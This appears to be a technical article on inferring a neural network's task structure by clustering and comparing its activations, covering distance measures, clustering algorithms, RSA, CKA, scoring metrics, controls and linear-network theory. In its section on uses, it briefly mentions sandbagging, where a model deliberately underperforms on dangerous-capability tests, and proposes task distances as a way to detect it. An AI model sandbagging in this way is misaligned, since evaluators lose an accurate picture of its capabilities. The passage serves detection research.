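# Recovering a neural network's learned task structure by comparing its activations across inputs

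## The question and what would count as an answer

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

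A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each layer computes an activation for every token. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The model then predicts the next token.

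Most networks of interest use one set of weights for more than one task. A designer can train a network on several labelled tasks at once, which is multi-task training in the narrow sense. A language model acquires its many abilities by learning to continue a very mixed collection of text. An instruction or a few solved examples in the prompt then select the task without changing the weights. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) starts from this observation. Some of a network's tasks are more alike than others. The question is whether a researcher can recover those similarities by comparing the network's activations across inputs, and whether the result agrees with how people have labelled the data.

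A small example shows why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose some prompts ask for a translation and others ask for a sum, and each kind is written in two formats.

| | Direct question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | What is the French for "bread"? | The French for "bread" is (A) vin (B) pain |
| Arithmetic | What is 36 + 59? | 36 + 59 is (A) 95 (B) 85 |

Most people would sort these by operation, with translation in one group and arithmetic in the other, but sorting them by format is also reasonable. The multiple-choice prompts require the network to match an answer to a lettered option, and the direct questions don't. Real datasets can also be grouped in more than one way. The grid puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) have four separate sets of labels, and each set groups the same puzzles differently.

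### Algorithms and classifiers

*A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, a LessWrong post by Kaarel and co-authors (February 2024), defines a task as whatever a dataset of inputs (or of input-output pairs) specifies. Translation, for example, is the set of prompts in the top row of the table, or the distribution those prompts come from. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include "prompts with an even number of letters", so it leaves open which sets of inputs matter to the network. Task structure describes which tasks are distinct, which are related, and how closely.

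Kaarel and co-authors suggest viewing a network's computation as a combination of simple algorithms for specific tasks and one or more classifiers that determine which algorithms to run on a given input. Their example is indirect object identification in GPT-2, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". One part of the computation finds the right name after another part, on this view, has determined that the sentence requires finding such a name.

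Later work has found things that look like the classifier half. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) learned to predict sequences from a fixed collection of random processes, each treated as one task. One of its components produced a vector for each sequence. These vectors formed diffuse clouds early in training and later separated into one cluster per task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found something similar in a full-sized model by decoding the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) into words. Some heads produced words that appeared to name the task, such as "cities" for a prompt about the capital of Japan. *Test, then Route* (2026) also cites evidence for a split midway through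 the network between reading a request and executing it.

None of this shows that every algorithm runs only when a classifier triggers it. Kaarel and co-authors suggest that all the algorithms might instead run on every input, with most having nothing to work on and the network adding up their outputs. They also explain why the original circuit study of indirect objects cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities. (A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that suffices to reproduce its behaviour on a set of inputs.) The study tested a component by replacing its output with its average output over the dataset. A classifier that gives the same output for every sentence in the dataset already outputs that average, so the replacement changes nothing and the method misses the classifier.

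The post then arranges tasks on a tree, in which the distance between two tasks measures how much computation they share. In the simplest tree, which the post calls unlikely, a single classifier runs on all inputs and then routes each one to a separate algorithm for its task. In a deeper tree, addition and subtraction might share most of their steps and diverge late, while translation branches off much earlier.

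A commenter on the post doubted that we should expect a tree, and wondered whether any firm line separates recognising a task from carrying it out. The commenter accepted that this objection needed an example of a set of tasks that a tree describes badly. The four cells of the table are such a set. We can count two cells as one step apart if they share an operation or a format, and two steps apart if they share neither. A tree that first separates translation from arithmetic puts direct translation questions as far from direct sums, which share their format, as from multiple-choice sums, which share neither. Branching on format first creates the same error for tasks that share an operation. Some of the test problems proposed in the post don't fit a tree either.

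Skills built from several others pose a different problem for the tree, because each branch of a taxonomy has only one parent. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on an artificial puzzle that combines four simpler ones. Of 40 networks whose training data included the simpler puzzles, 27 learned the combined puzzle, compared with none of 40 trained without them. A map of such a network's tasks would have to connect the combined puzzle to all four components. I would therefore treat the tree as one hypothesis about the shape of the task structure, which a clustering method that can only output trees cannot test.

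### The dataset's grouping and the model's

"Task structure" can refer to the dataset or to the model. The dataset's task structure is the grouping given by the labels or by the rule that generated the data. The model's task structure is the grouping implied by how the network processes the inputs. The 2024 post distinguishes the two, then says that it will not keep track of the difference. The difference is essential for judging evidence, because when activations don't match the labels, either the method failed to recover the model's structure, or it succeeded and the model's structure differs from the one in the labels.

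Kaarel and co-authors think the second case may well be the usual one. A dataset built by hand to specify a task might leave out inputs that the model handles in the same way, or combine inputs that it handles quite differently. For example, suppose a network uses one procedure for sums with small numbers and another for sums with large numbers, and also uses the second procedure when the sums are asked as direct questions. A dataset of multiple-choice sums labeled "the arithmetic task" would then combine two procedures and leave out the direct questions. They therefore want a method that discovers tasks by comparing and clustering individual inputs, without predefined groups.

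Behavioural evidence gives the warning some support. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 language models on 13 kinds of test from psychology. Grouping the tests by human cognitive category predicted the models' behaviour no more reliably than random groupings of the same size, and alternative groupings gave no reliable gain either. This is evidence against applying human categories to models, but it doesn't reveal the models' own categories, and the experiments examined only answers, not activations.

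Topics are particularly easy to mistake for tasks. Standard topic modelling sorts documents or words by subject matter, whereas Kaarel and co-authors have in mind something closer to a classification of the rule or skill that would most naturally predict each token. A text's subject can be unrelated to that skill. Answering "What is the French for thirty-six?" requires translation, although the question is about a number. "A baker in Lyon sells 36 loaves before noon and 59 after; how many is that?" is about France and bread but requires addition. Datasets for different tasks usually differ in subject matter too, so activations that encode only the topic could still produce clusters that closely match the task labels.

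### Grouping, relatedness and shared computation

The claim that activations reveal task structure can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Task structure can mean that inputs of one task group together, with activations closer to each other than to those of other tasks. Showing this requires comparing the groups with the task labels and with rival labels such as format, topic and length. A researcher who has only direct translation questions and multiple-choice sums may find two clean clusters, but cannot tell whether they reflect operation or format without inputs from the other two cells of the table.

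A stronger reading is that distances between the groups track how related the tasks are. Translation and addition alone cannot test this, because two groups have only one distance between them. If subtraction is added, it should lie nearer to addition than to translation. The researcher also needs a measure of relatedness that does not come from the activations, such as the rule that generated the data, or how much training on one task improves performance on the other. The choice of measure can change whether the distances look correct. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues found one set of internal features active when the model was about to give an antonym and another set for synonyms. The vectors that detect the two sets all point partly in the same direction, although the operations are opposites. This is the expected result if tasks count as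 related when they both relate one word's meaning to another's, but not if they must give similar answers.

The third reading is that grouped inputs share a computation, meaning the network runs the same steps on them. Establishing this requires an intervention as well as a map of positions. The researcher alters some internal component and checks that both formats of arithmetic change together. Lindsey and colleagues did this kind of test with prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They suppressed the antonym features and switched on synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model then produced a synonym in the appropriate language each time. They could also swap the word or the output language separately. This is good evidence of a shared operation, but the synonym features had to be about six times stronger than normal, and the examples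 are selected successes from a method that gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried.

An intervention also needs an unrelated task as a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, located the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks and then switched them off. With one of their two methods, removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components did. Two tasks can therefore depend on many of the same large components because nearly every task does. If switching off components breaks arithmetic in both formats, that is little evidence of structure specific to arithmetic until someone checks whether translation breaks too.

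A grouping of inputs may not match the computations they share. Lindsey and colleagues traced a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which takes part in computing 36 + 59. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next number was an end time, and in academic citations, where adding a journal's volume number to the year before its founding gives the year of publication. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year in one citation from 1995 to 1998, so the feature contributed to that prediction too. A clustering of whole prompts would be unlikely to group citations with sums. Prompts for the same task may also rely on different computations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task often fails on another.

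Clusters can also fail to show a property that the network computes perfectly well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two properties of each input, one easy to compute and one hard. It learned both without error, but the easy property accounted for more than half of the variation in the activations just before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the main directions of variation showed clear clusters for the easy property and no visible sign of the hard one. If format is easy to detect and operation is hard, a map of the four kinds of prompt could therefore show only the two formats, even if the network never confuses a sum with a translation. Comparisons between networks can also be misleading, because models trained on the same hard tasks sometimes looked less alike than models trained on different tasks.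 For simple linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) derives which kinds of solution make such comparisons reliable.

### Why the structure would be useful

Kaarel and co-authors give several reasons for wanting a model's task structure, which depend on different interpretations of the term. One is that a list of the tasks the model itself distinguishes would guide reverse engineering, by helping researchers choose which algorithms to look for and giving them something to check an explanation against. Reliable grouping might be enough for this. They also raise the more ambitious possibility, which they don't consider realistic, that the hard part of modelling language is learning which concepts to track and how they are related. If so, a good task map would provide much of what researchers hope to get from full reverse engineering.

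Another use is unlearning, the removal of a capability from a trained model. The post's example is a model that can help design vaccines but not a bioweapon. It describes the two skills as a long shared path that forks near the end. The later the fork, the less of the dangerous skill one can remove without damaging the useful one. The post adds that a model able to research a subject afresh might rediscover what it had lost. Unlearning therefore requires knowing what computation the skills share, which one can't reliably judge from whether they seem related. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of puzzles that used separate parts of the input, then deleted neurons to keep one family and lose the other. Some of the unwanted skill was often still recoverable, because the same neurons served both families. The frequency depended on the random starting point of training. Further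 training with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero did remove the unwanted skill.

Measuring generalisation requires a meaningful measure of distance between tasks. If we knew how far apart English poetry and French poetry are, for example, we could measure how far a model's ability extends beyond what it has practised, and compare that with a person's. These distances could also help reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test of a dangerous capability. Evaluators who know which tasks are close to the dangerous one could notice if the model does well on all of them and fails only the dangerous one.

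The post proposes ways to measure the distance between tasks, using activations, weights and learning, but reports no experiments with them. It says it was written quickly. A footnote warns that each method "could well turn out not to measure any reasonable kind of similarity", and that the methods would probably capture different kinds of similarity.

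## How activations are turned into a map of tasks and scored

The most direct proposal in *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* is to compare the activations themselves. A researcher chooses inputs, a layer and a token position, then records the activations and subtracts their overall mean. They then compute the distances between the activations, cluster them and compare the clusters with the labels. Choices at nearly every step can change the map, so two careful studies of the same network can disagree.

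### Recording the activations

Researchers usually keep the activation of only one token per prompt. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) uses the last one. In a model trained to predict the next token, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. But the model also prepares its answer there, so in late layers, multiple-choice questions might group by the letter the model is about to output, regardless of their content.

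Activations can also be recorded at other positions when the prompt has a fixed layout. The puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale* show three pairs of grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. The researchers recorded the activation at the bracket that closes the third pair, when the model had processed all three examples but no new grid to apply the rule to. They repeated this with eight sets of example grids per puzzle and averaged the eight activations, which removes much of the variation specific to particular grids. Averaging also reduces each puzzle to a single point, so the map can show whether related puzzles lie near each other but not whether the inputs of one puzzle form a group.

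Nobody can reliably predict which layer will work best, so researchers usually repeat the analysis at every layer. The choice of layer matters a good deal. In Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available language model, early layers separated the grid puzzles mainly by grid layout, and later layers mainly by the operation applied to the objects, such as recolouring or moving them.

### Measuring distance

Write $h(x)$ for the activation that the network computes for input $x$. The cosine similarity of two activations $u$ and $v$ depends only on the angle between them:

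$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

Subtracting the overall mean from activations before comparing them can greatly change their cosine similarities. Suppose two activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98 because the large first number they share dominates both. Their mean is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. Real activations have this problem too. Early studies that Doimo and colleagues cite found that the activations of different tokens point in similar directions, crowding into narrow cones. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the straight-line distance between two activations, since both move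 by the same amount.

The subtraction makes each cosine depend on which other tasks are in the dataset. If the data contain two tasks of equal size, their centred means always point in opposite directions, however similar the tasks are. Three equally distinct tasks always have cosines of −0.5, and adding a fourth changes them to −0.33. Kaarel and co-authors note more generally that a similarity of 0.08 means little until it is compared with the other similarities in the same set.

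To compare whole tasks, the researcher can average the activations for each task and measure how far apart the averages are:

$$\mu_A=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{x\in A}h(x),\qquad d(A,B)=\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert$$

Here $n_A$ is the number of inputs for task A. An alternative that Kaarel and co-authors mention in a footnote is to average the similarity over all pairs made of one input from each task. The two can rank tasks differently. With squared straight-line distance, the average over pairs is

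$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B$$

where $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance matrix of task A's activations, and its trace, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A$, is their total spread around their mean. A task with very varied inputs will therefore seem far from every other task on the pairwise measure, even if its mean sits close to theirs.

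Related tasks might also have distant means but vary along the same directions. Direct sums and multiple-choice sums could occupy different regions because of their format, while within each region the activations shift in the same direction as the answer grows. Kaarel and co-authors suggest comparing covariance matrices to catch such cases. One standard way is

$$\Sigma_A=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{x\in A}\bigl(h(x)-\mu_A\bigr)\bigl(h(x)-\mu_A\bigr)^{\top},\qquad s(A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_A\Sigma_B)}{\lVert\Sigma_A\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_B\rVert_F}$$

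The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two tasks vary along the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no direction of variation. Comparing variation this way needs far more data than comparing means. Each activation vector in LLaMA-7B, a small language model from 2023, has 4,096 numbers, so 200 inputs can show variation along at most 199 of the 4,096 directions.

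Besides distances between activations, the post's list includes checking whether two inputs pass through the same expert subnetworks and whether a probe or steering vector made for one task works on another.

### Clustering the points

The clustering algorithm k-means divides the points into $k$ groups, where the researcher sets $k$ beforehand. It tries to minimise the total squared distance from each point to the centre of its group:

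$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert h_i-m_j\rVert^2$$

Here $m_j$ is the mean of cluster $C_j$. The algorithm starts from $k$ trial centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Different starting centres can lead to different final groups. Because every point goes to its nearest centre, the clusters are convex regions with straight boundaries. k-means therefore works well for compact, roughly round groups of similar size, but badly for rings. Work that Doimo and colleagues cite found that language models represent days of the week and months in circles, which k-means would cut into arcs.

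Hierarchical clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two. The linkage rule defines how close two clusters are. Single linkage uses their nearest pair of points, so it can follow a curved group but may also join two separate groups through a few stray points between them. Complete linkage uses the farthest pair and favours compact groups. Average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. A variant called WPGMA takes a simple average each time two clusters merge: if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ become $\gamma$, the distance from $\gamma$ to any other cluster $\delta$ is

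$$d(\gamma,\delta)=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(d(\alpha,\delta)+d(\beta,\delta)\bigr)$$

The output is a dendrogram, a tree in which the height of each join is the distance at which two clusters merged. The algorithm doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, but getting a single set of clusters means cutting the tree at some height. It returns a tree for any data, including the four kinds of prompt from the first section, whose relations no tree can represent.

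Density-peak clustering treats a cluster as a crowded region surrounded by emptier space. Doimo and colleagues used a version of it to group exam questions. They first estimated the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of directions in which nearby points vary, from the ratio between each point's distances to its 32nd and 16th nearest neighbours. They then estimated the density around point $i$ as

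$$\rho_i=\frac{k}{N\,V_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of points, $k$ is 16, and $V_i$ is the volume of a ball that reaches the 16th nearest neighbour, calculated in the intrinsic dimension. A point counts as a peak if it is denser than all 16 of those neighbours and is not itself among the 16 nearest neighbours of any denser point. Every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour.

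Random clumping produces false peaks, so the algorithm then compares each peak with the saddle, the densest point on the border between two clusters. If a peak is not significantly denser than the saddle, the algorithm merges the two clusters. Doimo and colleagues also used the saddles to build a dendrogram with WPGMA linkage, treating two clusters as similar when the saddle between them is dense.

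This method can find clusters of any shape and doesn't need a preset number of clusters. The researcher still chooses how strict the test for a real peak is, and a stricter test gives fewer clusters. The method also needs plenty of points in few dimensions. Doimo and colleagues cite a finding that such density estimates are reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, and the intrinsic dimensions they measured went up to 22. A study with a dozen prompts couldn't use these settings, because no point would have 16 neighbours.

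All three algorithms put each input in exactly one cluster. A multiple-choice sum belongs with other sums and with other multiple-choice questions, so a method that allows overlapping groups might describe it better. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) present such a method in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*. They approximate a similarity matrix $S$ as $WW^{\top}$, where $W$ has a row for each item and no negative entries. Each column of $W$ is a group, and an item can have weight in several columns. They choose the number of columns by hiding some similarities and checking how well the rest predict them. In simulations, the method recovered the true groups well when overlap was low or moderate, and less well as the groups became more diffuse.

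### Comparing similarity matrices: RSA and CKA

Clustering compares points that lie in one space. Two networks, or a network and a brain, have no shared space in which to measure distances. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) starts from the problem that comparing a computational model directly with brain recordings would require specifying which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded channel.

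Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the matching by comparing relations between inputs. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* follows the usual two steps for 24 kinds of object. The researchers computed the dissimilarity between every pair of objects within each system, then took the Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the values, between the matrices from different systems:

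$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\bigl(D^{X}_{ij},\,D^{Y}_{ij}\bigr)$$

$D^{X}_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity of inputs $i$ and $j$ in system $X$, and the correlation is taken over all pairs of inputs. One of the matrices can come from a hypothesis. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes testing a model by comparing the distances it predicts with those measured in a brain region. For tasks, the hypothesis could be a matrix with 0 for pairs of inputs from the same task and 1 for pairs from different tasks.

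Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, is a close relative. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of activations from two networks, with one row per input, one column per unit, and the mean of each column subtracted. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

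The matrix $XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. *SOTAlign* (2026) shows that CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two similarity matrices, treated as long vectors. Rotating the activations or scaling them all by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, 2019).

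RSA and CKA require the same inputs in both systems. Entry $(i,j)$ of each matrix describes inputs $i$ and $j$, and both methods compare it with entry $(i,j)$ of the other matrix. If $X$ held translation prompts and $Y$ held sums, the third translation would have no relation to the third sum, and reordering the sums would change the score. The methods therefore suit a single set of inputs passed through several networks. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics* used CKA in this way to compare recurrent networks trained on the same task, and found that the networks clustered by architecture.

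Tasks with different inputs have to be compared inside one activation space, using means, cosines, covariances or clusters. The covariance formula above takes the cosine between matrices with one row per unit, so it needs the same units in both cases but not the same inputs, whereas CKA uses matrices with one row per input and needs the same inputs but not the same units. Two tasks can satisfy both conditions if they apply different instructions to the same list of words.

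CKA scores are misleadingly high when there are few inputs. With only two inputs, any two networks score exactly 1, because centring gives every similarity matrix the same pattern of signs and magnitudes. With a dozen inputs and thousands of units, two unrelated sets of random activations also score close to 1, because almost all pairs of inputs are equally far apart in both. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected version without this inflation, where a score near zero means no more agreement than chance would produce.

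A property can also get a low RSA score even when the network represents it clearly. If there are many prompts of each of the four kinds in the first section's table, and a difference in format adds 9 to the squared distance between two prompts while a difference in operation adds 1, the squared distances correlate at 0.99 with a matrix for format but only 0.11 with one for operation. Yet the network separates both perfectly. Mahner and colleagues tested this weakness in simulations with four independent properties plus noise. They split the matrix into separate dimensions and tested each property against the dimension that matched it best. This method detected the true properties at noise levels where RSA missed them.

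The choice of measure can matter even for basic questions. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt report in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that widely used measures often disagree about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

### Scoring clusters against labels

Suppose a dataset has 12 inputs, four from each of three tasks A, B and C. The clustering is correct except that it puts one B input in C's cluster, so the clusters contain 4, 3 and 5 inputs.

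Purity counts how many inputs carry the most common label of their cluster and divides by the total:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_{t}\,n_{jt}$$

Here $n_{jt}$ is the number of inputs in cluster $j$ that belong to task $t$. In the example, purity is (4 + 3 + 4)/12 = 11/12, or 0.92. Purity is easy to interpret, but it goes up as clusters get smaller. If each input forms its own cluster, purity is 1 even though the clustering shows no task structure.

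The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of inputs. Twelve inputs form 66 pairs. A pair counts as an agreement if the clustering and the labels both put it together, or both keep it apart. In the form that Doimo and colleagues give,

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{a+b-n_c}{a+b+c+d-n_c}$$

where $a$ is the number of pairs together in both groupings, $b$ the number apart in both, $c$ and $d$ the two kinds of disagreement, and $n_c$ the number of agreements expected by chance. In the example, 15 pairs are together in both groupings (six A pairs, three B pairs and six C pairs) and 44 are apart in both, so there are 59 agreements. There are 18 same-task pairs and 19 same-cluster pairs. Random assignment with those totals would give $18\times19/66$ pairs together in both and $48\times47/66$ apart in both, which adds up to 39.36. The ARI is then (59 − 39.36)/(66 − 39.36), or about 0.74. One misplaced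 input out of 12 has cost a quarter of the score.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much knowing an input's cluster tells us about its task. Mutual information between clusters and tasks is

$$\mathrm{MI}=\sum_{j,t}\frac{n_{jt}}{n}\log\frac{n\,n_{jt}}{n_j\,n_t}$$

where $n_j$ is the size of cluster $j$ and $n_t$ the size of task $t$. Like the ARI, the AMI subtracts the value expected by chance and rescales so that a perfect match is 1:

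$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{\mathrm{MI}-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}]}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_{\text{clusters}}+H_{\text{tasks}})-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}]}$$

$H$ is the entropy of a grouping, the amount of information needed to identify which group an input is in. Some versions divide by the larger entropy instead of the average.

The scores behave quite differently on other possible clusterings of the same 12 inputs:

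| Clustering | Purity | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B input in C's cluster | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| B and C merged completely | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| A split into two pairs | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Every input in its own cluster | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When B and C merge, the 16 pairs made of one B and one C input all become disagreements, and the ARI falls to 0.52. But if B is addition, C is subtraction and A is translation, merging B and C correctly describes the tasks at a coarser level. Splitting A could also be correct, if the network uses two procedures for it. A middling ARI can therefore mean that the clustering is noisy or that it found the right structure at a different level of detail. Telling these cases apart takes more than the score, but a table of which tasks ended up in which clusters is usually enough.

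*ConceptARC at Scale* uses a score that needs no clustering. It compares each puzzle's distance to a puzzle with the same label against its distance to a puzzle with a different label. The score is the share of comparisons in which the puzzle with the same label is closer, averaged within each label and then across labels so that common labels don't dominate. Chance is 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, the score for operations peaked at 73.4% at layer 39. This is well above chance, but the puzzle with a different label was closer in about a quarter of the comparisons, so a clustering algorithm would not have found cleanly separated groups.

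### Scoring the tree or the distances

The penalty for merging B and C arises from cutting the dendrogram at one height. Comparing the whole dendrogram with a reference tree avoids the cut. For each pair of inputs, the researcher records the height at which they first join in each tree, then correlates the two lists of heights.

Suppose two inputs of the same task are at distance 1, a B and a C input are at distance 2, and an A input is at distance 6 from any B or C input. Cutting the tree at height 4 gives two clusters and an ARI of 0.52, while cutting it at 1.5 gives three clusters and an ARI of 1. The reference tree puts inputs of the same task at distance 0, B and C one step apart, and A two steps from both. The order of the distances matches the reference exactly, so the Spearman correlation over the 66 pairs is 1, and computing it doesn't require choosing a cut. Correlating the distance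 matrix directly gives the same result here and is generally safer, because it doesn't first force the distances into a tree.

This kind of correlation can also detect an error that the ARI misses. If the example is changed so that A and B are the close pair and C is the distant one, with the reference as before, cutting the tree into three clusters still gives an ARI of 1, because the inputs of each task group together despite the wrong relations between tasks. The correlation falls to 0.55, and it stays positive only because inputs of the same task are still closest to each other. Without the same-task pairs, it is −0.5. Leaving those pairs out is therefore a better way to test whether distances track relatedness, since a high correlation over all pairs can come mostly from inputs of the same task grouping together.

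The number of tasks limits the evidence more than the number of inputs does. Three tasks have only three distances between them, so in a random arrangement the right pair is closest one time in three, however many inputs each task has. Ten tasks have 45 distances, but these aren't independent, because each task is part of nine of them, so the standard significance test for a correlation overstates significance. The usual remedy is to shuffle the task names at random many times, recompute the correlation each time, and count how often it is at least as high as the real one.

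### Controls

A high score may reflect the inputs more than anything the network has learned. The obvious check is to run the same analysis on the input embeddings, which are the vectors assigned to the tokens before the first layer. Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, did this with small transformers trained on artificial instructions. Each sequence contained an instruction, one input symbol and one output symbol, and they clustered the activation at the input symbol. Many tasks shared the same input symbols, so the embedding of that symbol could not identify the task. It is a weak baseline because it leaves out the words of the instruction, and an average of the embeddings over the whole prompt would be a stronger one.

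*ConceptARC at Scale* applies a stricter version of the same check. It describes each puzzle by simple visual features, such as grid size, colours and the number of changed cells, and recomputes the score using only comparisons between puzzles that look alike. The peak score for operations fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. Distances between the visual features themselves, which test the rival explanation that puzzles cluster by appearance, scored about 60% under the same restriction. The measured features therefore leave around 12 percentage points unexplained, though unmeasured features could account for some of that gap.

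The score also needs to be compared with that of an untrained network with the same architecture. Random layers still turn similar prompts into similar activations, so tasks with different vocabulary can form clusters before any learning. Tracking the score through training gives more detail than a single comparison. Wu and Varshney found that the agreement between clusters and tasks rose steadily in the layers above the embeddings, while the embedding baseline changed little.

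Running the procedure on shuffled labels shows what score it gives by chance. The ARI and AMI average about 0 for random groupings, but the best score from many layers will be higher by luck. For pretrained language models, Wu and Varshney report the layer that scored best on task labels. They also reduced the activations to three dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualizing high-dimensional data, when this improved the clustering. Both choices use the labels, so a shuffled run has to repeat them. The resulting inflation is probably small with the 8,800 prompts in that experiment, but it might be substantial with a few dozen.

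Random seeds affect both the clustering and the training. k-means and t-SNE depend on random starting points, and rerunning them with different seeds quickly shows how much the results vary. Training also starts from random weights, so two networks trained on identical data may organise their tasks differently. A claim about what training on the dataset produces therefore needs evidence from several trained networks, since clusters from one network describe only that network.

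The last control is to vary the number of clusters, or whatever setting determines it. In the 12-input example, moving from three clusters to two lowers the ARI from 1 to 0.52, even though the activations are the same. Doimo and colleagues reran their clustering without the test for real peaks, and again with a much stricter one. Someone using k-means can plot the score for each $k$ from two to well above the number of labelled tasks. If the agreement appears only when $k$ equals the number of labels, it depends partly on using the labels to choose $k$.

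## Theory: when a network's activations must reflect its tasks

Choosing a good layer and a good score helps only if training has put the task structure into the activations. Mathematical work on small networks gives conditions under which training must do so. It also shows that two networks with identical outputs can produce completely different maps.

### How a linear network learns a hierarchy

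The clearest case for recovery comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as flying. It has two weight matrices:

$$h=W_1x,\qquad \hat y=W_2h$$

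The single matrix $W_2W_1$ would compute the same function, so the extra layer adds no power, but it does change how the network learns.

Learning depends on the correlations between items and properties. The singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these correlations into modes:

$$\Sigma_{yx}=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,u^\alpha v^{\alpha\top}$$

The vector $v^\alpha$ places every item on one axis, for example from animal to plant. The vector $u^\alpha$ lists the properties that go with each end of the axis, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how much of the data the distinction explains. If the weights start small and the inputs are nearly uncorrelated with each other, the network learns each mode separately. A mode that starts at strength $\epsilon$ reaches full strength after a time of about

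$$t_\alpha\approx\frac{\tau}{s_\alpha}\ln\frac{s_\alpha}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ sets the pace of training. Strong modes therefore come first.

Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The singular values are 2.65 for what all four share, 1.73 for animals against plants, and 1 each for canary against salmon and oak against rose. Starting from $\epsilon=0.01$, the network separates animals from plants in about two thirds of the time it needs to separate the canary from the salmon. Between those two times, the canary and the salmon have almost the same activation, so clustering the activations would give two groups, and later four. A network with only one weight matrix learns all these distinctions at about the same time.

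Throughout training, item $i$ has the coordinate $\sqrt{a_\alpha}\,v^\alpha_i$ on axis $\alpha$, up to a rotation of the whole space, where $a_\alpha$ is the current strength of mode $\alpha$. At the end of training, the distances agree with the tree: the squared distance is 2 between the canary and the salmon and 2.73 between the canary and the oak. Saxe and colleagues derive the same pattern for a general model of hierarchical data, in which properties pass down the branches of a tree and occasionally mutate. In this model, the axes correspond to the tree's branches, and broader splits have larger singular values.

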